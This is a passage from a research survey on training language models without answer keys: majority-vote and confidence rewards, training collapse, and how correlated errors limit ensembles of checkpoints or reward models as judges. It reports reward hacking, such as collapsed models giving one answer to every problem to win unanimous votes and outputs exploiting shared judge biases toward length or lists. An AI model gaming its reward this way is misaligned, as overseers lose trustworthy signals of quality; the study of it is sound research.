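*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves a general version of this "rich-get-richer" process. If the same answer keeps winning the vote and its probability rises at every update, that probability converges to 1, whether or not the answer is right. The paper also reports training a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident outputs. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. It changed whether the model's top answer was correct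 on the other three.

The same arithmetic can still produce a large gain. If 70% of problems have nine right answers out of 16 and the other 30% are like the one above, accuracy on a single attempt starts at 49%. Complete sharpening makes the model always right on the first group and always wrong on the second, which raises accuracy to 70%, the same as the accuracy of the starting model's votes.

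On this account, accuracy should rise to 70% and stay there, but in practice a run's final accuracy can be higher than that of the starting votes or far lower than its own starting accuracy. The account treats each problem separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them.

### Training on majority votes

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model. For each update, they generated 32 outputs for each of 16 problems, gave a reward of 1 to every output that agreed with the vote, and trained the model with a reinforcement learning method closely related to GRPO. They trained separately on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 past AIME competition problems, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. They then measured average accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

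The model's accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level on every training set. On MATH and AIME, it essentially matched the peak of a model trained on true answers. On DAPO, the accuracy of both models rose together at first, but the self-trained model peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at 75% of the accuracy that the model trained on true answers finally reached, and then collapsed. Training for more than two passes through MATH also caused a collapse.

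The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. A model that always gives the same answer gets a unanimous vote on every problem, and therefore the highest possible reward. This is reward hacking, and nothing in the reward penalizes it.

Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Early stopping.** Accuracy peaked at about the same update on every test set, so true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to pick a good stopping point.
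- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO greatly delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached a level comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers. Choosing the problems by the size of the majority worked as well as choosing them with an answer key.
- **Fixed labels.** The starting model voted on every problem once, and training used those labels throughout. It remained stable, with accuracy comparable to the version that kept relabelling.

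The last result is directly relevant to labelling by earlier checkpoints, because the first checkpoint produced the labels. A model can no longer score well by giving every problem the same answer when the labels differ between problems and stay fixed during training. However, the first checkpoint solved the problems itself and a program compared the final answers, so the checkpoint did not have to judge newer outputs.

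### Confidence as the reward

A loop can also reward confidence directly, without a vote. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty. At each token, it compares the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution U, which gives every possible token the same probability:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

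Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Zhao and colleagues used a score based on it as the only reward in GRPO. The score is high when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. They compared this reward with rewards based on true answers and majority votes. All the trained models below started from Qwen2.5-3B and used the same 7,500 MATH problems.

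| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting code output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding true answers on mathematics and better on code, which was not in the training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *No Free Lunch*. They trained on the same problems, again with 128 per update, and included Qwen2.5-3B among their models. Self-certainty and two rewards for low entropy (entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability) generally helped for about 20 updates. Accuracy then fell, in some cases below the starting level, except for Qwen2.5-Math, which kept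 improving.

Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only slightly. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little or got worse, which fits this explanation because they had less to learn about format. Some of what looks like self-taught reasoning in these studies may therefore be a base model learning to present its answers properly. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument, also became rarer. They tend to be high-entropy points in a text, so a reward for low entropy discourages them.

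*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after tuning the settings for each. All five produced the same rise and fall, but the outputs failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a text made answers too short, because each added token lowers that probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred have about 0.00003. Rewards that averaged entropy over tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly, but training collapsed after about 1,000 updates even with the most stable settings.

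### Essays that only the judge likes better

Open-ended outputs such as essays need grades instead of votes. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had the same model grade a college application essay against a written rubric, revise the essay in response to its own comments, and repeat this five times. Three human annotators graded each draft with the same rubric.

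When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores for the originals were similar to those from human raters. Its scores then rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell at the last revision. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores kept rising together. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores for its later drafts went up.

No training took place, so the model's weights can't have drifted. The cause seems to be the context that the author and judge shared. When both were given the same number of earlier drafts, GPT-3.5's scores diverged from the human scores, but when one was given more drafts than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that was given one essay at a time also produced scores close to the human ones. Grading every output in a fresh prompt, as the Llama study did, avoids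 this problem but doesn't remove preferences built into the weights.

### Why wrong labels do little harm early on

Accuracy rises even though many votes are wrong from the first update. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the way training combines problems. Each update adds up the changes from a whole batch, and at ordinary batch sizes a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch of their main run, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the true answer on 82% of them.

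This works if the errors differ from problem to problem. Suppose each of 100 problems contributes one unit in a common, useful direction and one unit of error in a direction of its own. The useful parts add up to 100, but the errors partly cancel and add up to about 10. If the errors share one direction, they also add up to 100, and a larger batch doesn't help.

Wilson and colleagues tested the idea by corrupting true labels and measuring the cosine of the angle between the corrupted update and the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means the corrupted update points away from the correct one. When they flipped 20% of labels at random, the estimated cosine was still about 1. When they flipped the same share by a rule that favoured short answers, it fell to 0.29, and when they flipped 31% by that rule, it was −0.13. Majority-vote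 errors behaved like the random flips in all five models they examined.

This is a reason to worry about the preference for long answers in the loops of Yuan and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. It biases the labels in the same direction on every prompt, so averaging over batches doesn't remove it.

Even with errors that cancel, 20 updates with self-labelling raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH500 only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while 20 updates with true answers raised it to 84.5%. The errors of successive updates also shared a small common component. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the correct update. This seems to conflict with the good results that Shafayat and colleagues got from fixed labels. Training on old labels may improve a model more slowly but prevent a collapse that a run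 of 20 updates is too short to show.

### Why more problems can mean collapse

Whether the model gets worse depends heavily on the number of training problems. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, runs of 600 updates on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Even a run on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial votes were wrong did not collapse, and its accuracy on other competition problems improved. With so few problems, the model can apparently memorise an answer to each without changing its general behaviour much.

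Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation. In a simplified model with two possible answers, each problem's preference depends on one parameter of its own and one that all problems share. The shared parameter could stand for a general leaning towards a certain number or format. With N problems, each private parameter receives 1/N of the training, while the shared one receives a push from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows the rate at which each settles on its own answer and gives a shared leaning more time to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

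N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, and λ is the strength of the shared parameter. G is larger when the model is less certain at the start, and it reaches zero when the preferred answer has a probability of about 79%. In simulations with λ at 0.1 and a starting probability of 62%, the transition came at about 536 problems. This number is close to 512 only by coincidence, because λ was a free choice.

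Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to compare sums of digits. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, but it did once the direction was put back. Rewarding a balanced mix of answers across problems stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because another shared pattern took over. The experiment supports the mechanism in a tiny network, but nobody has yet measured these quantities in a large language model during such a collapse.

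Wrong labels remain part of the cause. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used true answers to find outputs whose voted labels were wrong and gave those outputs no weight in training, which substantially reduced collapse. But one model was sometimes unstable even when trained with true answers and without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so removing wrong labels does not guarantee stability.

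### Predicting and preventing the collapse

Researchers have tried to predict collapse from the starting model and to detect it early in training. Ding predicted it from measurements of the small Transformer, taken after brief training with true labels and before any self-labelling. The predictions ranked a run that collapsed as riskier than one that didn't 87% of the time, but they were much worse at estimating the actual probability of collapse. One network appeared to have almost no problems in the uncertain range, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

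*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trains a model on its own votes and counts the updates until fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. This count, the "Model Collapse Step", ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models, and models that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The study describes the test as label-free, although it defines reward accuracy by comparison with true rewards. An engineer can use the test to choose a model, but not to get warning of collapse during a run.

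*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a warning rule for a related problem, in which language-model agents trained with rewards for prediction can score well by becoming predictable. The rule raises an alarm when entropy has declined, prediction is nearly perfect and episodes run to almost their maximum length. Its thresholds came from four earlier collapses. It then detected all three new collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Three cases is a small sample, and a loop based on votes would need different signals.

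To prevent collapse, a designer can add a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that, for groups of G outputs in which one answer leads, the weight on the bonus must exceed 1/ln(G − 1), or about 0.37 for 16 outputs. If the program adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, the weight must be two to three times as large.

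They also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike leaves their order unchanged. In the example with 16 outputs, it could keep the five right answers from disappearing, but the nine wrong ones would still win the vote. When Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own votes for MATH500, the bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but accuracy on a single attempt was lower than without it.

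## Do earlier checkpoints make different enough mistakes to correct one another?

A bonus for rare answers can keep a right answer among the model's outputs, but the labeller still has to rank it above the wrong ones. When the newest checkpoint labels an output wrongly, older checkpoints can outvote it only if they don't make the same mistake. The correlation between the checkpoints' errors therefore limits how much an ensemble can correct, however many checkpoints are stored.

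### What averaging removes

Suppose J labellers score an output, and the score from labeller j differs from the output's true quality by an error e_j. Assume that each labeller's errors average zero, that all labellers have the same error variance σ², and that the average correlation between two labellers' errors is ρ. At ρ = 1 the errors always move together, and at ρ = 0 they are uncorrelated. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

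Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Uncorrelated errors would give σ²/J. The effective number of labellers is the number of uncorrelated ones that would do equally well:

J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Five labellers with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent labellers. As J grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ, so adding more labellers at that correlation can't raise J_eff above 1.25. In the table, "typical error" means the standard deviation.

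| Correlation ρ | Three labellers count as | Five count as | Ten count as | Ceiling | Cut in typical error from using five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.67 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2% |

Older checkpoints are often less accurate than the newest one, which breaks the assumption of equal variance. Suppose the newest checkpoint's typical error is 1, an older one's is r, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The variance of their mean is (1 + r² + 1.6r)/4, which exceeds the newest checkpoint's variance of 1 when r is above about 1.11. The plain average is then worse than the newest checkpoint alone. Giving the older checkpoint less weight can still improve on the newest checkpoint until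 r reaches 1.25, where the older checkpoint's best weight is zero.

Yes-or-no verdicts follow a similar formula. If two labellers wrongly accept shares p_1 and p_2 of false claims, they both accept a share

p_1p_2 + ρ√[p_1(1 − p_1)p_2(1 − p_2)]

If two labellers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, they both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they both accept 16.8%, so the second labeller rejects only 16% of the false claims that the first accepts.

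### Shared errors leave no trace in the scores

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, examine what the scores inside an ensemble can show about its errors. In their simplest model, each error has a part c that all labellers share and an independent part u_j of its own, so e_j = c + u_j. Averaging shrinks only the second part:

Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

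The labellers' disagreement about an output, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, has an expected value of Var(u)(J − 1)/J, where u is the part of the error specific to each labeller and J is the number of labellers. Shared error doesn't affect this value because it moves every score equally. With five labellers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, 84% of each labeller's error variance remains after averaging, and the other 16% appears as disagreement. A filter that discards outputs on which checkpoints disagree acts on that 16%.

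Suppose three checkpoints score a long answer 4.4, 4.0 and 3.6. If its true quality is 4.0, the errors are +0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the mean score is correct. If its true quality is 3.0 and all three checkpoints also overrate long answers by a point, the mean is a point too high, but the scores are the same. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that adding any amount to an output's true quality and subtracting it from every labeller's error leaves the scores unchanged. No calculation on the scores alone can therefore detect a shared error. Detecting one requires an outside measure of quality or a further assumption about how the errors arise.

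Logic can supply the further assumption. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, we know they must share an error, even without an answer key.

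The test covered 15 open-weight models and five datasets. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Checking for contradictory answers to opposite claims exposed 30% to 78% of these shared errors, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct verdict. The check also catches fewer errors if training makes a model answer opposite claims consistently, because consistent answers can still be wrong. A self-training loop could run the check on factual statements, but essays rarely have an exact opposite to grade.

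### Choosing the best of many outputs

Because a training loop keeps the highest scorer of several outputs, it tends to keep those that the ensemble overrates. For K candidates, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v ln K)

The loss of true quality compared with the best candidate in the group is on average at most 2√(2v ln K), where v is essentially the variance of the ensemble's mean error and K is the number of candidates. Raising K from 4 to 64 multiplies this bound by √3, or about 1.73. Using five labellers instead of one, with errors correlated at 0.8, lowers it by only 8%, and generating six outputs instead of four more than cancels that reduction. A preference pair also needs the lowest-scoring output, and choosing it favours outputs that the ensemble underrates.

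The bound is an upper limit, so the actual overstatement may be smaller. It assumes that the labellers' scores are on a common scale, that each labeller's errors average zero over the candidates for a prompt once any constant offset is removed, and that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. The candidates may depend on earlier scores only if the errors still average zero given those scores. This last condition can fail in a self-training loop, because each round moves the model towards outputs that the ensemble scored too highly. Afrin and Shihab say explicitly that their result does not cover this kind of training.

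The tests with real models fit the theory, though on a small scale. Four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. In another test, judges chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Five judges together picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and they overstated the quality of the chosen answer by less. Only 3% of the attempts were right, which left little room for any judge to help. Five alternatives to simply averaging the judges' scores were also tried, including taking the lowest score and weighting judges by their error correlations, but none reliably picked better answers.

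### Ensembles of reward models

Groups of reward models with a common starting point have been tested much more than checkpoint ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got the more favourable results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated a reward model with 7 billion weights as the truth and trained five much smaller ones on its labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The five models shared their pretrained weights and training data, and differed only in data order and the random starting weights of the layer that produces the score.

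Using all five reward models instead of one to choose the best of up to 12,500 outputs raised the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy labels. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean, also stopped the true score from falling as the number of outputs grew, but taking the plain mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent this decline.

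Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human judgements and varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from random weights, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. An ensemble could combine five models with different pretraining, or five with the same pretraining that differed only in fine-tuning.

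On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's on 85.3% of prompts on average, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for those whose members also differed in pretraining. Ensembles with shared pretraining therefore gained less than half as much over a single reward model as those with different pretraining. Reward models with the same pretraining also overrated one another's highest-scoring outputs.

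Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared faults. Training an assistant to score well with one of these ensembles raised the share of answers in list form to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human-judged data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong. In each case, the ensemble's members all scored the change as an improvement. Training also made the reward models' scores for the outputs differ more overall, so a growing difference between scores doesn't show that the shared errors are gone.

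Later results are also mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one model that had three scoring layers, and the true score was about the same. Either small differences are enough to get most of the benefit, or separately fine-tuned models have few useful differences. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the reward models' errors average out to zero, a model trained on n combined rewards approaches the best achievable result at a rate of 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, training converges just as reliably on the biased result. Mixing in unrelated models may not prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward from a mixed group of evaluators kept rising while true accuracy fell.

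Checkpoints of one run share their pretraining, so the better guide to them is the weaker of the two kinds of ensemble in the Google study, whose members also share pretraining. Checkpoints also share every update before they separate. *MotherNets* (2018), which presents a way to train image-classifier ensembles with less computation, notes that sharing passes through the training data makes members' errors positively correlated. However, successive checkpoints have learned from different outputs, while the Google study's fine-tuned reward models all learned from one dataset. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that image classifiers' errors overlap less as their training methods become more different. Rounds that change the data or the method might therefore give more useful checkpoints than rounds that repeat the same recipe.

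### Models from different companies share errors too

Models' errors are often correlated even when the models don't share a training run. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each item came from 100 human annotations. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and an estimated 94% for nine independent models with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

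The correlation was higher, at 0.44, when the judges chose the better of two answers, the kind of judgment a self-training loop requires. Asking the judges to reason before answering also raised the correlation on the sentence task, from 0.39 to 0.46. Methods that weight the judges by estimated reliability recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, apart from one method that gave unstable results.

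In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family were only slightly more alike than two from different families. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference when they estimated each model's verdict from its internal activity, with an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely differed, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them, because it also depends on how accurate each model is. These results suggest that much of the correlation comes from the questions themselves or from training data that most developers use. If so, replacing checkpoints with models from other companies would help less than one might expect.

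Members of a family are usually separate models, whereas a later checkpoint develops from an earlier one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across pairs of 71 models on multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. The figure was 97% for Llama 3.1 70B and a vision model that Meta built on it, a pair that more closely resembles two checkpoints. In a second set of 349 models, sharing an architecture raised the figure by about 8 percentage points and sharing a developer by about 7. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. If the same holds within a training run, checkpoints may make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate.

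Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had failed. An older checkpoint that grades by solving the problem itself would likewise mark its successor's correct answers as wrong on problems that only the successor can solve.

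Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about capable models. According to Gorbett and colleagues, Goel and colleagues also found that a weaker model's labels are less useful for training a stronger one when the two give similar outputs. A loop that uses old checkpoints as labellers is close to this situation, since the older model is usually weaker than the new one and similar to it.

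Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models acting as judges also favour their own writing, and the judges in the multiple-choice study sometimes gave inflated scores to other models from the same developer. Part of this bias cancels out in a self-training loop. If a checkpoint adds half a point to everything in a familiar style, it adds it to every output that M_t writes for a prompt, so their order stays the same. A preference for the outputs most typical of the model family is harmful because it changes which output scores highest. Older checkpoints probably share that preference, but nobody has reported how strongly.

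### Problems that models solve and then forget

Evidence from reasoning tasks is more encouraging. Training often makes a model fail problems it solved earlier, even as its average accuracy rises. Li and colleagues call this temporal forgetting. In their training runs on Qwen2.5 models, the final checkpoint was wrong and an earlier one was right on between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions in a benchmark.

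The highest figures come from GPQA, but guessing inflates them because its science questions have only four options. Eight independent random guesses at such a question include the right answer 90% of the time. On MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, which need worked answers, the range was 6.4% to 29.8%. That is still a lot of lost ability, and it explains how a vote over checkpoints could beat a vote over samples from the last checkpoint. Three checkpoints of one run together also beat a mixture of the last checkpoint and two models from other developers, by 4 to 9 percentage points on three competition sets. The outside models may have been worse at these problems, so the comparison doesn't prove that checkpoints differ more than separate models do.

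In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They saved 100 checkpoints over 500 updates. The last checkpoint solved 2,808 of the test questions, but 4,553 questions, 62% more, were each solved by at least three checkpoints. The threshold of three makes it less likely that these successes were luck than a threshold of one would.

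Some of this forgetting comes from how reinforcement learning selects training problems. With GRPO, a model learns only from problems on which its results are mixed, so the problems that affect each update change as the model does. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected successful solutions from such runs and trained new copies of the models on them, once in the original order and once shuffled. Training in the original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. For a 3-billion-weight Llama model learning to code, the average gap between a problem's best past accuracy and its final accuracy was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with shuffling.

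These differences can help an ensemble because they affect particular problems at particular times, but they may be avoidable. Mixing old successful solutions back into training reduced forgetting in the same study, and *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes another method that periodically reviews problems the model has already mastered. If a model forgets less, its earlier checkpoints' votes can correct fewer of its mistakes.

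Even when some checkpoints have the right answer, a vote may not select it. If three checkpoints in 100 solve a problem, the right answer wins only if the other 97 are spread over many different wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Bian and colleagues avoided this problem by using known answers to decide which old checkpoint to learn from, and on which questions. Training on the selected checkpoints' token probabilities raised average question-answering accuracy by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points. A loop without known answers needs another way to identify the reliable checkpoint.

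All of these studies tested checkpoints on answering questions, not on judging answers. The two abilities may change differently. A model can lose the ability to find a proof but still recognise a good one, and two checkpoints that solve different problems may both overrate long answers.

### How correlated are checkpoints' judgements?

Whether the scheme can work depends on how strongly successive checkpoints' errors in judging new outputs are correlated. If the correlation is 0.4, combining five checkpoints' labels removes over a quarter of the typical error. If it is 0.95, combining them removes almost none, and a single checkpoint would do almost as well with a fifth of the compute. Researchers do not appear to have published a direct measurement of this correlation for language models.

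The closest figures come from image classifiers. *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning* (2019) compared checkpoints from the end of one training run on 768,000 ImageNet photographs. Each checkpoint was right on more than 70% of them, but two consecutive checkpoints gave the same answer on only about 58%, and all of the last 20 agreed on 11.7%. Two checkpoints with 70% accuracy that agree on 58% of images can both be right on at most 58%, so they can both be wrong on at most 18%. Uncorrelated errors would coincide on 9%, so the correlation between their errors is at most (0.18 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.43. Higher accuracy would lower this limit. Five such checkpoints would be equivalent to at least 1.8 checkpoints with uncorrelated errors.

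Other image studies also found that checkpoints differ, but less than separately trained models. In *Checkpoint Ensembles*, Chen (2017) found that averaging checkpoints' predictions gave part of the benefit of a traditional ensemble on text, images and health records. Changing how the model is trained can increase the differences. *Boost Neural Networks by Checkpoints* (2021) changed the weight of each training example during the run, and the resulting checkpoints' outputs were much less correlated than those from an older checkpoint method.

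The estimate of 0.43 is probably too low for a self-training loop. The image classifiers learned their whole task during the run, whereas DPO keeps each new checkpoint close to the previous one. Mistakes can also vary more when choosing among a thousand kinds of object than when choosing the better of two answers. Since judges from seven families reached 0.44 when choosing between two answers, a value well above 0.5 seems likely for checkpoints. Five checkpoints would then be worth fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

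Measuring the correlation between checkpoints' errors requires outputs whose quality is known. If a stronger model supplies the reference scores, its mistakes enter every checkpoint's apparent error and look like errors the checkpoints share. A true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.7 if the reference scores had the same error variance as each checkpoint. Afrin and Shihab show that using two sets of reference scores with unrelated errors removes this distortion. Such a pair is hard to find for open-ended writing. The two reward models they tried as references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

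Random variation in grading distorts the result in the other direction, making checkpoints look more independent than they are. Suppose that 60% of the error variance in a single grade comes from faults all checkpoints share, 10% from faults specific to one checkpoint, and 30% from sampling. Averaging one grade from each of three checkpoints leaves 73% of that variance. Averaging three grades from the newest checkpoint alone leaves 80%, so about 20 points of the 27-point reduction come from grading three times and only 7 from using different checkpoints.

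## Does labelling by earlier checkpoints work on problems with one right answer?

When a problem has one right answer, an older checkpoint can solve it several times instead of grading the newer model's outputs. A program can then reward the outputs that match the checkpoint's most common answer. Researchers can measure how often these pseudo-labels are right by comparing them with an answer key kept out of training. Two experiments come close to this scheme. One uses an averaged teacher as the labeller, and the other pools the votes of two models that train side by side.

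### An averaged teacher that votes

In Co-rewarding-II, the averaged-teacher method from *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the student and the teacher each write eight outputs per question. The teacher's most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Student outputs that end in that answer get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and GRPO updates the student.

Labelling by a separate teacher has been compared with a majority vote among the student's own outputs. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one majority-vote run in which a wrong majority became almost unanimous while accuracy fell to zero. With a separate teacher, the student gets no reward for agreement among its outputs unless the teacher gives the same answer.

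The teacher uses the same averaging rule as Tarvainen and Valpola's, but its decay rate α_k rises with each update k:

α_k = 1 − [(α_end − α_start)/2] × [1 + cos(πk/K)]

K is the total number of updates, α_start is 0.99 and α_end is 0.9999. (As printed, the formula runs from 0.9901 to exactly 1, which makes little difference.) The teacher follows the student fairly quickly at first and hardly moves by the end, so the model producing the labels lags far behind the student. Over 300 updates, these values imply that the starting model still supplies about 22% of the teacher's final weights, and that the average student in the mixture is about 210 updates old.

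GRPO normally keeps a reference copy of the model in memory, and Co-rewarding-II uses that copy as the teacher, so it needs no additional model. But it needs twice as many outputs per question as the plain vote.

The table gives results after training on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 competition problems. The Llama model is instruction-tuned, but Qwen3-8B is the base version, which is not. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

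| Model and source of labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% | 31.2% |
| Plain majority vote | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% | 57.9% |
| Frozen first checkpoint | 78.0% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 15.9% | 58.5% |
| Averaged teacher | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% | 61.3% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% | 65.0% |
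| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 39.2% | 65.7% | 10.5% | 3.8% | 29.8% |
| Plain majority vote | 42.8% | 71.0% | 17.6% | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| Frozen first checkpoint | 45.0% | 76.7% | 17.9% | 8.0% | 36.9% |
| Averaged teacher | 49.8% | 78.6% | 19.7% | 8.0% | 39.0% |
| True answers | 49.4% | 78.2% | 25.9% | 9.2% | 40.7% |

The averaged teacher gave both models a higher average score than the plain vote did. For Llama, it came within two points of using true answers. Qwen3-4B gained more, rising from an average of 46.9% with the plain vote to 58.1% with the averaged teacher.

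Training on the 7,500 MATH problems gave smaller gains. Across six models, using the averaged teacher instead of the plain vote changed scores by −0.4 to +1.8 points, with slight drops for two of them. Many of these differences are small, since two points on MATH500 are ten problems.

### Lag and keeping up

An averaged teacher lags behind the student but improves as the student improves. A frozen teacher lags without improving, so comparing the two separates the effects. On DAPO-14k, replacing the current model's vote with the frozen teacher's raised the average by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.9 for Llama. Using the averaged teacher instead added another 2.8 and 2.1 points. On MATH, the frozen teacher changed the average by −0.1 points for Qwen3-8B and +0.5 for Llama, and the averaged teacher added another 1.8 and 1.3.

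In these scores, it matters more that the labeller keeps up with the model than that it lags behind. But the scores don't measure protection from collapse, which is the main benefit lag is supposed to provide. For Qwen3-4B on DAPO-14k, the published majority-vote results come from before the model collapsed, when its accuracy on MATH500 was 73.4%. Afterwards it was 2.8%. The other majority-vote scores on DAPO-14k probably also come from before a collapse, because the validation curves of those runs collapsed too. An engineer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, and could easily end up with the collapsed model.

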